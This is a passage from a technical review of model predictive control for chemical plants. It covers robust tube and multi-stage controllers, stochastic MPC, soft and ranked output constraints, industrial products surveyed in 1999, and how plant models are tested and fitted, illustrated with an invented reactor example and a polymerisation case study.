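The remedy is to plan a policy, a rule that gives the input for each state the plant might reach. Nikolaou notes that fixed plans perform nearly as well as policies in several practical problems but can be far worse in others. Searching over all possible rules is usually intractable, so designers choose a simple form in advance, typically a planned input plus a fixed multiple of the deviation from the plan.

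### Tightening the limits

A method that needs less computation keeps the ordinary optimisation, with a single forecast that assumes no disturbances, but tightens its limits to leave room for error. The room needed depends on whether the calculation includes later corrections. The table gives the largest possible gap between the real and the planned reactor temperature, first with fixed inputs and then with a correction of −0.7 times the gap at every step.

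| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.49 | 5.19 | 9.70 |
| With correction | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With fixed inputs, the plan's temperature limit must fall from 8 to 7.8 at the first step and to 2.81 at the tenth. At the thirteenth step, no temperature is permitted. With the correction, the limit never has to fall below 7.6.

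Allan and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Limón Marruedo, Álamo and Camacho for a tightening method that preserves recursive feasibility. For linear plants, *Feasible Model Predictive Control with Bounded Disturbances* (Hovd, 2006) computes the region where feasibility is certain despite the disturbances, and builds a very simple controller on it. For the reactor, one extra rule would be enough: the forecast for the next step must lie between −3.8 and 3.8. The real temperature then stays between −4 and 4, and from 4, full cooling brings the next forecast back to 3.8. Computing the region is the hard part on a large plant.

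### Keeping the plant inside a tube

Tube MPC combines tightened limits with a correction. The optimiser plans an undisturbed path, and a simple feedback rule keeps the real plant within a fixed distance of it. Let z be the planned temperature, v the planned input and e = x − z the error. The controller applies

u = v − 0.7e

The plan follows z(next) = 1.2z + v. Subtracting this from the equation for the real reactor leaves

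e(next) = 1.2e − 0.7e + w = 0.5e + w

The guarantee follows in four steps.

1. If the error is at most 0.4, then half of it plus the worst disturbance is at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. An error that starts within 0.4 therefore stays there. This band is the tube.
2. The correction can use up to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of the input. The plan must leave that much spare, so |v| ≤ 0.72.
3. Holding a planned temperature z steady takes an input of −0.2z. With at most 0.72 available, the plan must end between −3.6 and 3.6.
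4. The real temperature can be 0.4 further out, so the guaranteed range is −4 to 4, where the undisturbed proof gave −5 to 5.

The planned path includes no disturbance, so the earlier proof of recursive feasibility applies to it unchanged. At x = 4, for example, the controller can start the planned path at z = 3.6 with a planned input of v = −0.72. The correction adds −0.28, which brings the total input to −1, or full cooling, and the next temperature lies between 3.6 and 4.

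The result matches the widest range that any controller could guarantee, but this depends on having only one variable and a sensible correction. A correction of −1.7 times the error would keep the error within the same 0.4, but would require reserving 0.68 of the input. The plan would then have to end within 1.6, and the guaranteed range would shrink to −2 to 2.

In *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005), the optimiser also chooses where the planned path starts. If the reactor's plan had to start at the measured temperature, the controller would reject any measurement above 3.6. Letting the plan's starting point z be anywhere within 0.4 of the measurement extends the accepted range to 4. Stability now means that the reactor settles into a band around its target and may keep moving within it. Rakovic and Mayne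 (2005) describe the online problem for their linear tube controller as a standard quadratic program, only marginally more complex than the one without disturbances.

Raising the disturbance bound does cost money. In the reactor, each 0.1 added to the bound lowers the highest temperature that the controller can guarantee to hold by 0.5, and higher temperatures are more profitable. Setting the bound too low therefore increases profit until a larger disturbance arrives. If the disturbance w stayed at 0.25 with the reactor at 4, full cooling would not be enough, and the temperature would pass 8 after 16 steps. Exceeding the bound briefly would usually do no harm, since the next disturbances would probably be milder, but the proof would no longer apply.

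### Nonlinear plants, wrong parameters and imperfect measurements

The reactor's tube has the same width everywhere because the model is linear. If the term 0.1x² is added to the model, as in the earlier nonlinear example, and the correction stays the same, the width depends on the planned temperature. Around a planned temperature of 0, the real temperature can rise 0.44 above the plan. Around 1, it can rise by 1.0, which uses all the cooling. At 1.5, no tube exists, because a constant disturbance of 0.2 makes the error grow without limit.

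Mayne writes that designers cannot easily compute such a changing tube in advance. His alternative replaces the linear correction with a second predictive controller, which steers the plant back towards the planned path. An offline search then determines how much to tighten the plan's limits. If the search tests only a sample of disturbances, it gives a probability that the limits will hold, not a proof for every disturbance.

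A wrong parameter can also be treated as a disturbance. If the reactor's true growth factor is between 1.15 and 1.25, the model's error at a temperature of 4 can reach 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is the whole bound and leaves no room for changes in the feed. If the true factor were 1.3, even an undisturbed reactor would escape from any temperature above 3.33, so the guarantee up to 4 would be false.

The derivation also assumed a perfect thermometer. If its reading can be wrong by 0.1, the correction acts on a false error, which adds as much as 0.07 to the disturbance and widens the tube to 0.54. The corrections then need 0.45 of the input, and the highest temperature the tube can hold falls from 4 to 3.3.

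Many states of a real plant have no sensor, so the controller has to estimate them. Subramanian, Lucia and Engell stress in *Economic Multi-stage Output Feedback NMPC using the Unscented Kalman Filter* that estimation and model errors are always present. Yet controllers commonly treat the estimate as exact, according to *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with State Estimation* (2017). *Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback* (Messina, Tuna and Teel) gives conditions under which this practice is still robustly stable.

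### Scenario trees and a polymerisation reactor

Some plants have a few large uncertainties, such as an unknown reaction rate, and a tube wide enough for these would leave little room to operate. Multi-stage MPC represents them by a tree of scenarios. The tree starts at the plant's present state and branches at each step into one future for each assumed value of the uncertain quantities. Branches that leave the same point must share the same input, because measurements cannot yet distinguish them, but later inputs may differ. Lucia and Engell explain in *Potential and Limitations of Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that this lets the plan adapt to future measurements and makes it less conservative.

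The tree grows exponentially, so with nine combinations of values and twenty steps, branching at every step would produce more than 10¹⁹ scenarios. Designers therefore stop the branching after the first step or two and assume that the uncertain values stay constant from then on. The controller will build a new tree at the next cycle.

Lucia, Finkler and Engell applied the method to a semi-batch polymerisation reactor in 2013. *Handling uncertainty in economic nonlinear model predictive control* (Lucia, Andersson and colleagues, 2014) presented a more demanding comparison, using a model of an industrial reactor from the chemical company BASF. The controller sets the monomer feed and two coolant temperatures to make 20,680 kg of polymer as fast as possible. It must keep the reactor within 2 °C of 90 °C for product quality. For safety, the unreacted monomer must never be able to release enough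 heat to take the contents above 109 °C if all cooling failed. Feeding faster shortens the batch but leaves more unreacted monomer in the vessel.

The heat of reaction and the reaction rate could each be up to 30% above or below their expected values. Combining the low, expected and high values of each gave nine scenarios. The scenario tree branched once, and each plan covered twenty steps of 50 seconds.

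An ordinary controller that aimed for the middle of the temperature band violated limits in all three cases with the higher heat of reaction. Planning with the highest values of both parameters prevented the violations, but the average batch took 3.35 hours. Multi-stage MPC also stayed within every limit and averaged 2.10 hours. When both parameters had their expected values, a batch took 1.84 hours with multi-stage MPC, almost the same as the 1.81 hours with the ordinary controller.

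Lucia and colleagues report that batches took about 60% longer with worst-case planning than with the multi-stage controller. Part of this difference came from the controllers' objectives rather than the scenario tree. The worst-case controller aimed for the middle of the temperature band, while the multi-stage controller could maximise production anywhere inside it. With a perfect model, that change of objective alone shortened batches by about 7.5%.

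The last four rows of the table make a fairer comparison, because those controllers all maximised production and checked the same nine scenarios.

| Controller | Average batch (hours) | Average computing time (s) | Longest computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case parameters, aiming for mid-band | 3.35 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| One fixed plan for all scenarios | 2.63 | 1.11 | 2.54 |
| Plan with a constant linear correction | 2.34 | 13.87 | 128.2 |
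| Plan with a time-varying linear correction | 2.29 | 45.43 | 182.6 |
| Multi-stage | 2.10 | 1.13 | 1.55 |

Batches took 25% longer when the controller's plan did not account for future measurements than they did with multi-stage MPC, which plans over a tree of scenarios. Adding linear corrections recovered part of the lost time, but the longest calculations exceeded the 50-second time step. In this nonlinear reactor, multi-stage MPC was both faster to compute and more productive than the linear corrections.

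The evidence comes from simulations with perfect measurements, and the reported batch times are for the nine combinations the controller had planned for. For a nonlinear plant, staying within the limits in those nine cases does not prove that the controller will do so for every value in between, although the extremes are often the worst cases. *Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with verified robust constraint satisfaction* (Lucia, Paulen and Engell, 2014) addresses this gap by computing bounds on the plant's possible states. *On the Practical Design of Tube-enhanced Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Subramanian, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2022) combines a scenario tree with a tube, so the tree doesn't need to represent every small uncertainty.

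### Accepting a small probability of violation

Robust methods plan for the worst disturbance, however rare it is. Stochastic MPC uses the probability of each disturbance, and typically requires the plan to stay within a limit with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted probability of violating it. Mayne (2019), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC; what is the correct formulation?*, shows that the two approaches can tighten limits in the same way. The resulting margin is large enough to cover the error with probability 1 in the robust version and 1 − ε in the stochastic version.

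Suppose the reactor has a temperature limit of 3, and w follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the correction of −0.7e, the error's standard deviation settles at about 0.115. If ε is 5%, the plan may go up to 2.81, compared with 2.6 under the tube for |w| ≤ 0.2. But a controller that acts once a minute and plans right up to 2.81 would break the limit about 72 times a day. If ε is one in a million, the expected rate drops to about once in two years, and the plan may go no higher than 2.45. This is stricter than the tube because |w| exceeds 0.2 almost 5% of the time under the normal distribution, and the tube's proof holds only if it never does.

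Recursive feasibility cannot be guaranteed when disturbances follow a normal distribution, because a normal distribution has no largest value. The reactor's cooling is limited, so from any temperature a large enough disturbance takes it above 5, where even full cooling cannot bring it back. Such a disturbance always has a positive probability, so eventually one, or a run of smaller ones, will push the reactor past 5. No design can make that probability zero, though the wait may be immensely long if the reactor runs far from 5.

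Mayne reports that some researchers get round this by assuming bounded disturbances after all, and others by dropping the limits on the state. One method switches permanently to an unconstrained control law once the plant has strayed too far. Mayne concludes that stochastic MPC still lacks fully satisfactory terminal conditions. The predicted spread of states can also grow until no plan satisfies the constraints. *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with State Estimation* therefore stops the growth after a set number of steps, and tests this on a simulated semi-batch reactor. Bradford, Reble and colleagues (2019) apply stochastic MPC to polymerisation in *Economic stochastic nonlinear model predictive control of a semi-batch polymerization reaction*.

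Stochastic MPC can also lose a property that ordinary MPC provides, which is that the plant settles at its target when nothing disturbs it. Rawlings and McAllister simulate two tanks, the first of which drains into the second at an uncertain rate. The controller's objective penalizes deviations in the second tank's level 200 times as heavily as deviations in the first. Both tanks start at their set points and no disturbance occurs, yet the stochastic controller lowers the first tank's level by 0.6 in the model's units and keeps it there. This cuts the effect of the uncertain flow on the second tank by 60% and lowers the expected penalty.

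### Is the added complexity worth it?

Mayne, who had done much to build this theory, asked in 2015 whether research on robust and stochastic MPC was going in the right direction. He objected mainly to the size of the online problem. A modest process controller has 150 states, 50 inputs and at least 50 output limits. At that size, even ordinary MPC can look only about ten steps ahead. One stochastic method would sample several thousand disturbance sequences and check the limits for each, which makes about 100,000 constraints. For nonlinear plants, planning a separate control rule for every future step looked harder to Mayne than finding one good rule offline, which MPC was meant to avoid.

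Mayne also worried about the people who run the controllers. A carmaker can have experts perfect one design and use it in every car. Chemical plants differ from one another, and their staff, who are rarely control theorists, have to maintain the controller and understand what it is doing. He recommended keeping the online controller simple, such as ordinary MPC with tightened limits, and doing the heavy computation offline.

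The polymerisation study weakens the objection about computing time, because its multi-stage controller needed at most 1.55 seconds of each 50-second step on an ordinary laptop. But the model had only ten states, three inputs and two uncertain parameters, far fewer than in Mayne's modest example. Each further uncertain parameter with three possible values would triple the number of scenarios. For linear plants, tube-based control already keeps the online problem simple, as Mayne wants.

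Rawlings and McAllister accept much of the criticism. Both they and Mayne quote the control theorist W. M. Wonham, who warned in 1969 that modelling randomness brings only marginal gains unless the disturbances are very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway". Rawlings and McAllister consider this pessimism entirely justified when the aim is to hold a set point, since ordinary MPC already tolerates small disturbances. When the aim is profit, they argue, an accurate model of the randomness can bring significant gains, and they cite work on battery systems. They also prove that stochastic MPC tolerates small errors in the assumed probabilities. They say it is an open question how well either kind of controller tolerates errors in the plant model itself.

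## Which limits do plants treat as hard, and what happens when not all can be met?

Robust and stochastic controllers stay feasible by leaving room for disturbances. Most industrial controllers use a simpler method, soft output limits, where the optimisation penalises violations but allows them. It then has a solution after any disturbance, but nothing guarantees that a temperature will stay below its limit.

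### Limits that a controller can always keep

A controller can always keep its inputs within their limits because it sets them. If the calculated valve opening is 110%, the software can send 100% instead. It can't correct a temperature this way, because temperature also depends on the plant and its disturbances. Suppose operators want the invented reactor to stay at or below 3, and a disturbance has taken it to 3.5. Full cooling gives 1.2 × 3.5 − 1 = 3.2, so a controller with a hard ceiling of 3 has no permitted plan, even though a second step of full cooling would bring the reactor down to 2.84.

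In *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, Afonso and Galvão separate physical limits from operating limits. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, whatever the software settings. The people who run the plant choose the operating limits, such as a temperature range that favours the most profitable reaction. They usually set these limits tighter than the physical ones, and can relax them if keeping to them would make the plant less safe.

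Engineers treat some equipment limits as limits on outputs rather than inputs. The basic loops, not the predictive controller, move the valves, so engineers typically add the valve positions to the problem as extra outputs, each with a range to stay in, as Qin and Badgwell report. The hard limit then applies to the set value that the controller sends to those loops.

### How a hard output limit can destabilise a plant

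Enforcing an output limit can do harm even when a permitted plan exists. The danger is greatest in plants with an inverse response, where the output first moves the wrong way. Cold water fed to a boiler drum, for example, collapses steam bubbles and lowers the water level before raising it. A simple plant of this kind follows the rule

y(next) = −u(now) + 2u(previous) + d

If the input u rises by 1 and stays there, the output y falls by 1 at the next step, then settles 1 above where it started. The input limits are |u| ≤ 10 and the output limit is y ≤ 1. The plant is at rest with u = 0 when a disturbance d = 2 arrives and stays. The lasting remedy is to lower u to −1, which first pushes y up to 3, then brings it to 1 from the second step onwards.

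A controller that predicts one step ahead and treats the output limit as hard cannot allow that first step, so it has to raise u to at least 1. This holds y at 1 but adds 2 to the following output, so the next input must be at least 3, and the one after that at least 7. The fourth would have to be 15, and the problem becomes infeasible. Changing the weights in the objective would not help, because the limit alone forces the input up at every step.

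Nikolaou gives two cases in which an output limit destabilises a controller that is stable without it. In the first, the controller's model leaves out a short delay, and the output must stay between −1 and 1. The output returns to its target after a disturbance of up to 1.70, but swings more and more widely after one of 1.75 or more. Without the limit, the controller is stable for disturbances of any size. In the second, the model is exact, but the plant has an inverse response, and the limit applies to the output two steps ahead. With a very long forecast, deviations eventually grow by a factor of 1.45 per step if the controller plans one move, and 2.63 if it plans two.

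### Putting a price on violations

A soft constraint replaces "y ≤ limit" with "y ≤ limit + s", and the objective penalises the slack s. Since s can be as large as necessary, a softened output limit can never make the problem infeasible.

The form of the penalty matters. Suppose the reactor is at x = 3 with no disturbance and a soft ceiling of 3, and its controller predicts one step ahead. The next temperature is 3.6 + u, so meeting the ceiling requires u = −0.6. The controller minimises u² plus the penalty.

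| Penalty | Chosen input u | Violation s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × s | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 × s | −0.6 | 0 |
| 10 × s² | −0.545 | 0.055 |
| 100 × s² | −0.594 | 0.006 |

With a linear penalty of weight ρ, the objective for any plan that breaks the ceiling is u² + ρ(0.6 + u). Its slope is 2u + ρ, or ρ − 1.2 at u = −0.6. If ρ is below 1.2, cooling slightly less reduces u² by more than it adds in penalty, so the controller breaks the ceiling. If ρ is 1.2 or more, any violation adds more in penalty than it removes from u², so the ceiling holds.

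A quadratic penalty has no such threshold. The slope of s² is zero at s = 0, so the first small violation adds almost nothing to the objective, and the controller's solution always includes some violation. With weight q, the violation is 0.6/(1 + q), which shrinks as q grows but never reaches zero.

The value 1.2 is the ceiling's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the ceiling were loosened. A penalty is exact if, whenever the hard problem has a solution, the softened problem has the same one. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) study such penalties in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. A penalty equal to a weight times the sum of all violations is exact if the weight exceeds the largest multiplier.

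The multiplier changes with the state of the plant. In the reactor it is 2(1.2x − 3), which rises from 1.2 at x = 3 to 2 at x = 3.33. That is the highest temperature from which full cooling can still meet the ceiling at the next step, so a weight of 2 is enough everywhere in this example. On a large plant, the designer would need a bound on the multipliers of every limit in every state. But according to *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance*, engineers usually find the necessary degree of softening by trial and error.

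A weight that is too low can lead to a far larger violation than the 0.1 in the table. With weight 1, the one-step controller keeps applying u = −0.5 at every cycle. The temperature climbs to 3.1, 3.22 and 3.36, and at the ninth step it passes 5, beyond which even full cooling cannot bring it back. Every optimisation along the way has a solution. With the quadratic penalty of weight 10, the reactor instead settles at 3.06. An engineer who knew this could set the soft ceiling at 2.94 to hold the temperature at 3.

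*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large linear penalty term may be detrimental. One reason is that an exact penalty reproduces the behaviour of a hard limit, including its faults. In the inverse-response plant, a one-step controller with an exact penalty makes the same moves of 1, 3 and 7 as before. It then raises the input to its maximum of 10 and leaves it there, with the output at 12, above its limit of 1.

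A longer forecast fixes this. If the controller plans a single move, forecasts three or more steps ahead and minimises the sum of the violations, it sets u to −1 immediately, and the output is above the limit for one step. *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* (Hovd and Braatz, 2004) improves the control of inverse-response plants by varying the penalty weights over the forecast.

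### Large and brief, or small and long

The penalty also determines the shape of an unavoidable violation. The inverse-response plant can reach u = −1 in one move or in several equal ones. The table shows how far the output exceeds its limit in each case.

| Moves to reach u = −1 | Violation at each step | Largest | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
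| 3 | 1.33, 1, 0.67 | 1.33 | 3 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 3.38 |

Among these four plans, a penalty on the sum of violations is lowest for the single move, which ends the violation soonest. A penalty on the largest violation is lowest for four moves, and a penalty on the sum of squares is lowest for three. None of these penalties is right for every plant. A catalyst may survive an hour slightly above its temperature limit but not a minute far above it, while a product tank may absorb a short burst of bad material more easily than a long run of slightly impure product.

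In 1999, Scokaert and Rawlings studied the trade-off between how long a violation lasts and how large it gets. As Afonso and Galvão describe their work, one method finds the earliest time from which the plant can meet all its limits and ignores the limits on the plant's state until then. This ends the violation as soon as possible, but its peak can be large, so Scokaert and Rawlings made reducing the peak a secondary aim. Their alternative is a soft constraint that penalises the sum of squared violations, which they preferred to penalising the peak because it shortens the violation.

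Afonso and Galvão compared the minimum-time and soft-constraint methods in a simulation of a frictionless vehicle that started at position 1.5, outside its permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5. The minimum-time method brought the vehicle back within all its limits sooner. With lower penalty weights, the soft-constraint method behaved more like a controller with no position or speed limits.

### Ranking the limits

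Weights become hard to choose when a controller has dozens of limits in different units. The engineer must decide how many degrees of excess temperature are as bad as one per cent of impurity, and the weights must also be consistent with those on input moves and missed targets. Qin and Badgwell cite this difficulty as one reason vendors introduced ranked limits in the late 1980s. With ranked limits, the controller gives up the least important limit first.

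Ranking the limits in advance also fixes the order in which to relax them, which avoids a difficult search when not all of them can be met. Nikolaou points out that finding the set of limits whose relaxation does least damage to the objective is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Several commercial products dropped the lowest-ranked limits until the problem had a solution. A dropped limit no longer restrains the plan, so its violation may be larger than necessary. Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001), in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling*, instead relax each limit by the smallest amount that the ranking allows. Their ranking is absolute, so an engineer who writes one must be willing to accept any increase in a less important violation in exchange for even a tiny reduction in a more important one. In their example, violations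 of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000, listed from most to least important, count as better than 0.10, 0.011 and 0, because the second violation is smaller by 0.001.

An absolute ranking can be applied by solving one optimisation for each rank, but Vada and colleagues need only one linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear limits, before the usual quadratic program. A linear program has a finite number of solution types, and within each type one violation trades against another at a fixed rate. An offline algorithm works through the types and finds a single set of weights that gives the right ranking in all of them. Ordinary soft constraints do not guarantee the ranking, because the controller also weighs their penalties against the control objective. Vada and colleagues doubt that any choice of weights could then reproduce a strict ranking from every starting state. They therefore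 recommend strict ranking for the most important limits that a controller may relax, such as alarm limits.

A controller that ranks its limits can be proven stable if each limit ranks higher at later steps of the forecast than at earlier ones. Violations then move towards the present and end within a finite time, after which the plant settles at its target. The proof assumes an exact model and a bounded range of states. In a test on a simulated refinery column with four states and five inputs, the limits that could be relaxed were ranked by commercial value. Product quality came first, with gasoline ahead of diesel because it is worth more, and a high production rate ranked above saving energy. The physical limits were not ranked because the controller could not relax them.

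### Softening without losing the stability proof

The runaway reactor with a penalty weight of 1 shows that feasibility alone does not keep a softened controller stable. *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) explains how softening breaks the usual stability proof. That proof shifts the old plan forward one step, appends a terminal action, and concludes that the optimal cost must fall. If the terminal set is also soft, the plan may end where the inputs are too weak to supply that action. Even if they are strong enough, the extra step may violate an output limit, and the penalty can give the shifted plan a higher cost than the old one. The optimal cost is then no longer guaranteed to fall.

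The proposed remedy is to soften the output limits but keep a hard requirement that each plan end in a terminal set. This set is larger because only the input limits must hold in it. In the reactor with a ceiling of 3, a one-step controller whose plans must end at or below the ceiling accepts temperatures up to 3.33. If the end of the plan must respect only the limits on heating and cooling, the controller can accept temperatures almost up to 5. Softening can't extend the range further because the cooling is physically insufficient above 5.

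The plan may also aim for a temporary resting point if it cannot yet reach the real target. One slack variable allows violations at that resting point, and others allow further violations on the way there. Zeilinger and colleagues prove that, with this design, the plant settles at its target from every state the controller accepts, even if the plant is unstable without control. When all the limits can be met, the controller behaves as it would with hard limits. The optimisation problem is harder to solve than a quadratic program but still convex, and a large example took milliseconds to solve.

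The soft-constraint method can also be combined with a tube, which keeps the plant within its limits for disturbances up to an assumed size. A larger disturbance can push an output past its limit, but the soft constraints ensure that the controller can still compute a plan.

Earlier proofs for soft constraints mostly covered plants that are stable without control, which need no terminal set. Some of the designs in this earlier work remain stable from any starting state and after any disturbance. However, according to *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (2022), they perform much worse in normal operation because their terminal penalties are too cautious.

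### What the products did in 1999

Qin and Badgwell put preventing violations of input and output limits first among the aims of an MPC controller, ahead of reaching the most profitable operating point. The products they surveyed handled input limits very differently from output limits. All ten controllers allowed hard limits on the size of each input and on how fast it could change. Two enforced these limits with simple methods. PFC calculated its moves without limits and then clipped them. DMC-plus set any input that would exceed its limit to that limit, then recalculated the others. Both methods keep inputs within their limits but lose some performance, and it is hard to predict how much.

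The treatment of output limits varied much more. The table's second column describes the limits on the path to the resting point, and the third shows whether the calculation of the resting point could relax them.

| Product (vendor) | Output limits along the path | Soft output limits at the resting point |
|---|---|---|
| DMC-plus (AspenTech) | approximated by set points | yes, with ranked outputs |
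| Aspen Target (AspenTech) | soft | no |
| RMPCT (Honeywell) | soft | no |
| SMOC (Shell) | soft | yes |
| Connoisseur (Invensys) | soft | no |
| HIECON (Adersa) | soft, with ranked hard limits as an option | no separate calculation |
| PFC (Adersa) | soft, with ranked hard limits as an option | no |
| NOVA-NLC (DOT Products) | soft, with hard limits as an option | no separate calculation |
| MVC (Continental Controls) | soft | yes |
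| Process Perfecter (Pavilion) | soft | yes |

DMC-plus uses a set-point approximation for output limits. It sets a target at the limit and sharply raises the weight on that target when the forecast shows a violation. According to *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002), DMC-plus and RMPCT could also apply hard output limits, but only in the steady-state calculation. These controllers could therefore require the plant to settle within the limits but let it cross them on the way there.

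DMC-plus switched itself off in some infeasible cases. One involved outputs such as a tank level, which keeps rising or falling unless the flows in and out balance. If a large disturbance left the controller unable to stop this drift at steady state, it shut down with a warning. Qin and Badgwell suggested penalising the drift instead, so that the controller would stay on and limit the drift as far as it could until the disturbance faded or an operator widened its limits. DMC-plus and RMPCT also turned off immediately if the sensor for an output marked as critical failed. Such a shutdown leaves the unit to the basic loops and the operators when the plant may already be in difficulty.

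DMC-plus also shut down if its forecast ended far from the resting point, which was the closest any product in the survey came to a terminal condition. DMC-plus and SMOC both penalised the difference between the last planned input and its resting value. If the plant is stable without control, a large enough penalty has roughly the same effect as requiring the plan to end at rest. Qin and Badgwell accepted that the penalty effectively made DMC-plus stable when its model was exact, but found that no product made full use of the stability theory then available.

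Only Honeywell's RMPCT accounted for model error automatically. The engineer entered estimates of how wrong the model might be, and the software chose the tuning that performed best in the worst case. This makes the controller less sensitive to a poor model but does not bound the plant's temperatures. Engineers using the other products varied the model in simulations and checked that the controller still behaved well.

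The comparison relies mainly on what vendors said about their own products, and Badgwell had joined AspenTech by the time it was published. The products it describes were sold more than 25 years ago. Later evidence is less detailed. Zeilinger and colleagues wrote in 2014 that soft constraints were often used in practice and that the standard versions generally had no stability guarantee. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright's observation that most industrial controllers do not account for disturbances in their planning is consistent with this. Neither work compares individual products, so the table does not show which features vendors offer today.

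### Why plants did without the proofs

The survey covers thousands of installed controllers that mostly worked without a formal guarantee. They are good evidence that model-based optimisation is practical, but weak evidence that it is practical to prove a controller will satisfy its constraints. Formal guarantees were missing for technical as well as historical reasons.

Many process units settle by themselves. If the reactor's growth factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2, a deviation would shrink to 11% in ten steps and to about 1% in twenty, without any control action. Nikolaou explains that engineers traditionally used a long forecast and only a few planned moves for such plants. This lets the plant come to rest before the forecast ends, which has much the same effect as a terminal condition. The unstable reactor used to illustrate the proofs is therefore a harder case than most of what these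 products controlled. Several of the products could not represent an unstable plant, because they described a plant by a response that must eventually level off. But this argument supports stability, not safety, because a plant that always comes to rest may still cross a temperature limit on the way.

The proofs also assumed conditions that rarely hold in a working plant. Nikolaou lists seven for the basic stability proof, including a perfect model, no disturbances, a fully measured state and limits that never change. In a refinery, operators change limits and take inputs out of service, and sensors fail. Each combination of available inputs and outputs is a different control problem, and a terminal set designed for one may not be valid for another. Qin and Badgwell consider it nearly impossible to check all the combinations in advance. Just twenty inputs, each either available or not, give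 more than a million.

Robust control theory did not provide the missing guarantee. Qin and Badgwell complained that most of the published results dealt only with the dynamic optimisation and would fail for "something as simple as a setpoint change". An industrial controller recalculates its steady-state target every minute, so a proof for a fixed target covers very little of its work. Plants also had a separate safety instrumented system, which made the lack of a guarantee easier to accept.

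Qin and Badgwell still thought that vendors were missing a commercial opportunity. Engineers spent much of their time simulating a controller before switching it on, and no set of simulations could cover every combination of active limits. A controller that was stable by design would need less of this testing, and robust guarantees would make tuning faster. They expected both to reach commercial products eventually, but advised buyers in 2002 to choose a vendor mainly for its experience with the particular process.

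## Where does the plant model come from, and how long does it stay accurate?

Every proof so far has assumed a known rule for the reactor, x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, and a known bound on w. On a real unit, engineers usually have to find the rule by disturbing the running plant and recording its response. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou report in *MPC* that testing and model fitting often take more than half of a project's time.

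### Testing a running plant

Engineers begin with a pre-test, in which they move each input, repair sticking valves and faulty sensors, retune the basic loops and measure how long each output takes to settle. In the main test, according to Qin and Badgwell, engineers step each input 8 to 15 times, usually one input at a time. The test can take 5 to 15 days and runs around the clock, with engineers watching. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation, but nobody may retune a basic loop, because that would change the response the engineers are trying to measure.

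Darby and colleagues recommend that the average step in a plant test last a third of the time the plant needs to settle. For a unit that settles in three hours, that means one-hour steps. If the unit has ten inputs and each needs twelve steps, the test would take about 120 hours, or five days.

The effect of each step must also stand out from the plant's ordinary fluctuations. Engineers usually aim for a signal at least six times as large as the noise, so if a temperature varies by half a degree on its own, a step should move it by at least three degrees. Forbes and colleagues point out that the experiments that produce the best data are also likely to push the plant outside its operating limits.

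Software then fits a model to the record, typically by least squares. The simplest common form describes how each input affects each output with three numbers, the gain, the delay and the time constant. If opening a steam valve by 2% has no effect on a temperature for five minutes, then gradually raises the temperature by 3 degrees, the gain is 1.5 degrees for each 1% of valve opening and the delay is five minutes. The time constant is how long the temperature takes to complete 63% of its rise. Other products store the whole response as 30 to 120 coefficients. Forbes and colleagues report that many practitioners prefer the three-number form even when it fits slightly worse, because someone who is not a control expert can judge whether the numbers are plausible.

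After testing the controller in simulation, engineers connect it to the plant and compare its predictions with the measurements before they let it adjust anything. Commissioning then takes two to three weeks. Darby and colleagues estimate that 50–70% of this effort goes into the models, which engineers may have to adjust or replace. Some combinations of limits occur only in certain seasons, so the team may not see them before it leaves.

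Engineers have no clear rule for when to stop testing. Qin and Badgwell found no tool that could determine whether the data were adequate, and they reported that plants generally tested longer than necessary as a result.

### Fitted models and first-principles models

The alternative is to derive a model from first principles, such as the conservation of mass and energy. These models cost more to develop but predict the plant's behaviour over a much wider range of conditions. In one nonlinear product that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, a typical model had between 10 and 100 equations. First-principles models still need plant data to set quantities such as reaction rates and heat-transfer coefficients. Most industrial controllers use fitted linear models, because process units differ so much that the expense of deriving a model for each is hard to justify.

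A fitted model mainly interpolates between its test data, so engineers cannot expect it to be accurate outside the tested range. The most profitable operating point is often at a limit. Darby, interviewed by McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control*, therefore advises testing near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point. But no plant would deliberately bring a reactor close to a runaway to measure how fast it heats up. A safety proof based on a fitted model would therefore depend on the model where engineers have tested it least. A first-principles model is more trustworthy there, provided it includes every reaction that matters at high temperature.

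Optimisation can also turn a small fitting error into a large mistake. Suppose two inputs, a and b, each raise two outputs by exactly 1 per unit, but the fitted model gives b's effect on the second output as 1.05. According to the model, lowering a by 20 and raising b by 20 would leave the first output unchanged and raise the second by 1. In the real plant, neither output would change. If a higher second output is profitable, the optimiser will choose this large, useless move. Darby and colleagues warn that the problem tends to get worse as controllers get larger. One remedy is to force the two inputs' effects in the model into an exact ratio, so that it no longer predicts a gain from the move.

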